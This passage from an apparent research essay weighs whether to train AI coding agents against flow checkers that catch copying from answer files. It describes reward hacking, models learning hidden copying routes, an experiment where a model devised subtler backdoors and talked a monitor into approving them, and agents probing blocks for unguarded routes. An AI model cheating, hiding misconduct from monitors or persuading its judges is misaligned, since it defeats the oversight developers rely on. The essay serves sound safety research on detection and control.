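Even when the checker is left out of the reward, the task reward trains the model to copy if copying is possible and earns full marks, as it did in all ten of Wong and colleagues' runs without a detector. The 10 per cent of honest models in the example is therefore partly a result of what the developer chose to reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda also note in an earlier abstract that cheating in training can generalise to broader misalignment.

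Bayes' rule shows how the two considerations combine:

odds of honesty after passing = odds before the test × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the honest models' pass rate divided by the copying models' pass rate. Keeping the checker out of training protects the ratio. Training on the checker may ruin the ratio but improve the odds before the test, and the net effect can go either way.

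MacDermott's example assumes that the penalty makes none of the 81 flagged models honest. If a share x of them instead learn to solve tasks honestly and the rest switch to unflagged routes, all 100 models pass and 10 + 81x of them are honest. This is a higher proportion of honest models than selection gives if x is more than about one half.

The table also includes a second test with the same error rates. This test is not used in training, and its errors are independent of the checker's.

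| Use of the checker | x | Second test | Models that pass, of 100 | Honest among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | – | No | 18 | 50% |
| Penalty | 0 | No | 100 | 10% |
| Penalty | 0.25 | No | 100 | 30% |
| Selection | – | Yes | 9 | 90% |
| Penalty | 0 | Yes | 18 | 50% |
| Penalty | 0.25 | Yes | 34 | 80% |

Selecting with both tests gives the best result, but the developer has to train about eleven models for each one that passes. With a penalty and one held-out test, the developer has to train about three. A developer who can afford only one large training run will usually get a model that fails and have strong reasons to release it anyway.

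The last row depends heavily on the second test staying accurate. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, judges outside the reward lost about three-quarters as much accuracy as the judge the model was trained against. If the second test passed 70 per cent of copying models instead of 10, the honest share in the last row would fall from 80 to 36 per cent.

### What determines whether the penalty makes models honest

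Nobody has measured x for a flow checker and an answer file. Research on other detectors suggests what it might depend on.

One factor is whether the penalty conflicts with the rest of the reward. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes an abstract by Kaufmann and colleagues, who divide a reward into a part that depends on the model's reasoning and a part that depends on its final output. They predicted that training would make the reasoning less informative when the two parts conflict, but not when they are independent or aligned. In their experiments, the reasoning did become less informative when the parts conflicted, and conflicting rewards were difficult to optimise.

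Kaufmann and colleagues' framework fits the earlier contrast between injection flaws and answer files, though they did not design it for code analysis. A penalty for copying answers conflicts with the task reward on any task that the model can't solve, so x is probably lower for answer files than for injection flaws.

The decision also depends on how hard it is for a dishonest model to satisfy every detector at once. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put backdoors (hidden flaws that an attacker can use) into code without being detected. When the model was penalized by a monitor that read only the code, it used its reasoning to devise subtler backdoors. When the monitor read both the reasoning and the code, the model used its reasoning to persuade the monitor that the backdoor was harmless. When both monitors affected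 the reward, reasoning no longer helped the model succeed. This is encouraging, but the experiment rewarded backdoors directly, and it shows only that one model failed to find a way past two particular monitors.

Evasion also has to occur before training can reinforce it. In a small experiment, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* found that the model's cheats were mostly low-effort and obvious, and almost never hidden. If that holds for a flow checker, penalizing the obvious routes may prevent most forbidden flows, at least in a short training run.

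A sound checker changes the argument more than any of these, because a small change to a program can't turn a flagged copy into an unflagged one. MacDermott's assumption that the test is easy to get around is then wrong for most ways of hiding a flow, though timing channels and policy mistakes can still let one through.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively concludes that developers should train on some proxies for good behaviour, and maybe many, while holding others out for evaluation. A proxy is anything measurable that stands in for what the developer wants. The essay warns that a simple penalty is fairly likely to teach behaviour that is hard to detect. It favours responding to a detection by fixing the environment or by training the model on a general principle that rules out the whole class of misbehaviour. If a model copied from an answer file, the principle might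 be that submissions must come from solving the task. According to the essay, such training should also discourage copying by routes that no checker has flagged.

The essay also quotes an exchange between Neel Nanda, one of Wong's co-authors, and Bronson Schoen. Nanda argues that all training optimizes some proxy, so it makes little sense to forbid one kind without evidence that it is worse. Unit tests are a proxy too, and models learn to cheat on them. Schoen replies that the important thing is having a detector that has never been used in training. He also fears that companies will use any technique that seems to work until somebody proves it teaches concealment, and he thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answers that detectors differ, so breaking one kind may leave another intact.

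The two positions differ less on flow checkers than they appear to. Both allow a developer to train on one checker if an independent check remains, and both make it important to find out whether that check is independent.

### What the alternatives teach the model

Removing the agent's access to the answer file teaches the model nothing about the checker. The model can't copy from the file, so no update can reward copying. Kim and colleagues treat access to sensitive data as one of seven design choices that affect an agent's security, and the safest setting is no access. The drawback is that the model doesn't learn to leave a readable file alone. If that matters in deployment, the developer can put a readable answer file in a few held-out tasks and see whether the model uses it.

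When the agent needs some access, the developer can enforce flow rules outside the model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as using two models. One plans from the user's request, and the other reads untrusted data but can't call tools. An interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that this requires no change to the model, but that CaMeL's plans use a subset of Python. Features such as exceptions and code that inspects itself make it hard to guarantee that no forbidden flow occurs.

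*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels everything an agent reads and aborts if a tool call would break the policy. To stop labels from spreading, FIDES stores restricted data in variables that the planning model can pass to tools without reading. With GPT-4o and the policy enforced, it completed 8 per cent more AgentDojo tasks on average than a basic planner. It guarantees only explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows, so an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order.

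Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because full noninterference would in effect prevent an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret. That restriction would severely limit an office assistant, but it may be acceptable when the secret is an answer file. No legitimate programming task requires the agent to read the expected answers, so a developer could refuse every submission from an agent that has done so. A protected test runner would still be allowed to release pass or fail results.

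*SPA* also covers implicit flows. Its planner writes a complete plan in a small language without arithmetic or user-defined functions, and a verifier checks the plan before any tool runs. On AgentDojo, turning on the flow rules reduced the share of completed tasks from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. Most of the drop came from plans that used untrusted tool results in actions requiring trusted data. That requirement protects against hostile input, so the drop is weak evidence of how many tasks would fail if the rules protected only one secret file.

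### A block is also a training signal

If a developer trains a model inside one of these systems, the incentive to get around the block is almost the same as under an explicit penalty, because a blocked attempt earns nothing and one that gets around the block earns the full reward. With the earlier rewards, an unblocked copy earns 3.5. An honest attempt earns 1.55 on average, or about 1.4 if the system wrongly blocks one attempt in ten. With those wrongful blocks, the gap is 2.1, nearly as large as the 2.25 under a penalty of 3. At β = 0.5 and with the same starting shares, the odds of an unflagged copy against honest work are about 0.75, compared with 1.0 under the penalty.

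Blocking an agent can even speed up its search for a way past the block. Suppose each new attempt at copying has a one-in-1,000 chance of taking a route the system misses. An agent that submits once per rollout finds such a route in 0.1 per cent of rollouts. If it learns of each refusal and can try 20 times, it finds one in about 2 per cent.

*SPA* prevents this feedback loop within a query. The planner gets one attempt and never receives the verifier's verdict, so it can't keep revising an unsafe plan until the verifier accepts it. Reinforcement learning would restore the loop across queries. Rejected plans would get less reward than accepted ones, so the next update would make plans like the accepted ones more likely, even though the planner never receives a verdict.

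Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *APPA*. When their system blocks a call, it provides remedies that would make the call acceptable. The agent might have to complete an earlier step, get approval for that one call, remove sensitive content with a trusted tool or do the work in an isolated branch. An agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88 per cent of a set of office tasks with the full system, but only 35 per cent without the remedies.

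Such detailed feedback could help in training, because an honest agent that triggers a false alarm learns how to continue. But a copying agent also learns which approvals exist. APPA lets a deployer choose who gives these approvals, and one option is a language model judge. If a blocked submission could go to such a judge during training, training would push the model to persuade the judge, even if the flow tracking was sound. A fixed rule or a human reviewer would be safer.

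Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 1,320 guarded episodes. If the episodes were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.2 per cent, but they reuse 44 task designs, so they are not fully independent. The attacks came from hostile text in the agent's data, not from a model that had been rewarded in training for getting past the guard. APPA's formal guarantees hold even if the model is hostile, but they exclude covert channels such as timing.

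Blocking works best in training when it makes copying impossible, not just unrewarded. If every attempt to open the file returns the same "not found" message as a missing file would, the agent has nothing to copy and can learn little about the rule. If the system blocks only some uses of the file, the agent can still gain by finding one that isn't blocked.

### Screening and held-out checkers

Screening gives the model a weaker signal than a penalty, but it still rewards copies that the checker misses. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* predicts that screening will miss subtler cheating as models improve, and calls it an open question whether screening is better or worse than a penalty. With either method, the checker is no longer an independent measure of the model, because it has influenced the model's training.

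Inoculation prompting uses no detector. The developer asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, for example by telling the model that it may use the answer file. The model should then associate copying with permission rather than learn to copy in general. This method needs no labels and teaches the model nothing about a flow checker, but the model may copy more during training and get less practice at solving tasks.

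If a developer uses one checker to penalise the model and holds another back, updating the first needs care. Nanda is more worried about retraining a probe every hundred steps than about keeping it fixed, because repeated retraining could teach the model to represent things in ways that no probe can read. Flow checkers differ in that once a developer corrects a rule about files or library functions, the checker catches that flow in every later program, whatever happens inside the model.

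But the developer has to find out that a rule is missing. Suppose the held-out check finds a copying program that the training checker missed, and the developer adds a rule to catch it. If this happens every week, the training checker will gradually come to detect everything the held-out check can. The remaining copying will be the kind that neither detects, and both will report that the model is clean.

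### Selection as slow optimisation

Choosing between models or tasks has the same effect on a smaller scale. Choosing one checkpoint from 20 can pass at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, from the held-out check to the model. A yes-or-no penalty on each of Wong and colleagues' 102,400 rollouts can pass up to 102,400 bits. Selection is therefore much slower, but it can still do harm, because one bit is enough to choose between a training recipe that produces visible copying and one that produces hidden copying.

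Selecting environments with a held-out check can be harder to notice. Suppose 100 training tasks leak their answers and the check finds 90 of them. The developer is right to repair those 90, because doing so removes real opportunities to cheat. The other ten still reward copying, but the check now reports no problems in any of the 100 tasks, and the developer learns very little about those ten from the clean result.

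*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Beren Millidge, who compares repeated adjustment to the problem of multiple comparisons in statistics. If a bad training recipe has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the developer tries ten small variations, the chance that at least one passes is 65 per cent. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error by the number of attempts, would require a test that a bad recipe passes only 1 per cent of the time. Millidge suggests scrutinising models more closely after more rounds of adjustment, and keeping some checks that stop the whole process if any fails.

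These measures control luck, but a recipe that produces copying the check never detects will pass however strict the threshold is.

Developers who try to keep a signal out of training can also let it in by accident, as Redwood Research's account of exposed reasoning at Anthropic shows. A developer who wants to hold out a flow checker should therefore restrict who can read its results and record each decision that used them.

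### Which arrangement fits which case

The best option is to close the boundary, if the developer can. This means keeping the answer file on a separate machine that returns only pass or fail and limits the number of calls. The developer then has no reason to include the flow checker in the reward and can run it as an alarm. A flag would probably mean the boundary has a hole, which the developer should repair before resuming training.

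Sometimes the boundary has to stay open, but the checker is sound for the flows that matter. Such soundness requires a restricted language, labels that persist across files and processes, and a reviewed policy. It is then reasonable to enforce the checker's rules during training, either by blocking violations or by penalizing them, because there should be few unflagged routes to reinforce. The developer should first measure false alarms on programs that follow the policy, since strict rules can lead a model to earn more reward by giving up than by attempting the task. A held-out two-run test is still necessary because a sound checker can enforce the wrong policy.

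The decision is hardest when the developer's only measure is a heuristic checker with known gaps. If the tasks are difficult and the model could copy from an answer file, the developer should keep the checker out of the reward. A penalty would remove the only evidence of copying when the incentive to hide it is strong. The developer can still use flags to find leaky tasks and repair or drop them, although each round of repairs makes the checker somewhat less useful as evidence. If copying keeps spreading and the developer can't remove the opportunity, it is better to stop training on those tasks until a second kind of check exists. The two-run test is usually the easiest to build.

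This advice is too strict for flaws that are easy to fix. For SQL injection, a developer can reasonably risk penalising the model with a heuristic checker, provided they later test some of the programs by running attacks on them.

A developer who has several checks that work in different ways can train on one and hold back another. The static checker is the natural choice for the reward because it is fast enough to score every rollout and the flows it misses are reproducible. The developer should hold back the two-run test and reruns of the whole agent on a sample of tasks. Before a large training run, the developer can use a small one to estimate x by counting how many flagged copies turn into honest solutions and how many into unflagged copies. If most become unflagged copies, the developer should take the checker out of the reward rather than just raise the penalty.
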